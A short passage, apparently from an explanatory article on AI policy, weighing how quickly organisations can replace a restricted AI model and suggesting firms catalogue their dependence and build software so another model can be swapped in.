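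The chairs support restrictions, so they have an interest in saying that removing a system later would be slow. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, but thousands of firms without its deadline or eager suppliers could easily take longer. Even if "years" is too pessimistic, limiting dependence is easier while a system is still optional.

A company can prepare while still using such a model. It can record every product and process that relies on the model, and build its software so that another model can replace it. These steps would prepare the company for a ban on one country's models, but not for a ban on the whole class.
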